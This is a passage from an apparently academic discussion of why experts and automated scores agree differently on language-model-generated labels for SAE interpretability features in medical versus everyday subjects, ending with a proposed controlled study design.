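Feature selection probably explains much of the difference between these results. The best specialist result comes from features near the top of the automated scores, whereas the 723 candidates that the psychologists judged had passed only a simple statistical filter. The general-language samples may also have been easier to judge than average. *From Input to Output* chose its 40 features to cover low, middle and high scores, so some were clearly good and others clearly bad. When a second language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, reassessed the same kind of description for a larger set of features, it agreed with the first model on only 80.4% of pass-or-fail decisions. One likely reason is that the larger set had more borderline cases.

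The task also affects how much experts agree. Predicting whether a feature fires has a right answer, and people can often find it by matching the label to words in the text. Rating a label from 1 to 5 requires each person to decide how much an imprecise word should count. The four clinicians rated the intensive-care labels this way, and their ratings would probably have varied for everyday labels too. But the researchers in *From Input to Output* and the psychologists also made judgments, and both groups agreed fairly well, perhaps because each had a narrow question and could see the evidence for the answer.

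Everyday features aren't consistently easier, so specialist subjects are unlikely to be the main cause of the difficulty. Paulo and Belrose picked out the odd text only 65% of the time for general-language features, and the researchers who sorted such features with Kim and colleagues' tool did only slightly better than automatic scores. For image networks, even the best labels that Oikarinen and colleagues tested had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations. All three studies used harder tests or less favourable selections of features than the studies that found agreement above 90%.

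The raters also differ in background. Interpretability researchers know what SAE features tend to look like and may interpret them in the same way as the people who wrote the model's instructions. Clinicians and psychologists judge whether a term applies by a professional standard, which a language model may not follow. This could explain why the psychologists rejected so many of the model's choices while agreeing with one another.

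Automated labels in specialist subjects can reflect a real pattern in the data but claim more than the data can establish, an error that seems mostly absent from everyday subjects. The label "plural nouns" describes what is on the page, but "cardiogenic shock" also asserts a cause, and a feature described as typical of a leukaemia subtype implies that other subtypes lack it. In both medical cases, the specialists objected mainly to the extra claim. Automated tests of when a feature fires would often miss this problem.

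The existing studies differ in almost every respect, so they can't show how much each of these causes contributes. A direct test would randomly sample features from one language model that reads clinical notes, some for everyday matters such as dates and family members and others for medical concepts. The same explainer would label them all, and the same clinicians would use the labels to predict when the features would fire on new notes. Clinicians are well placed to judge both kinds, so any remaining difference in accuracy would be much easier to attribute to the subject matter. Researchers would also have to match the two groups on how often their features fire, since medical concepts are often rare.
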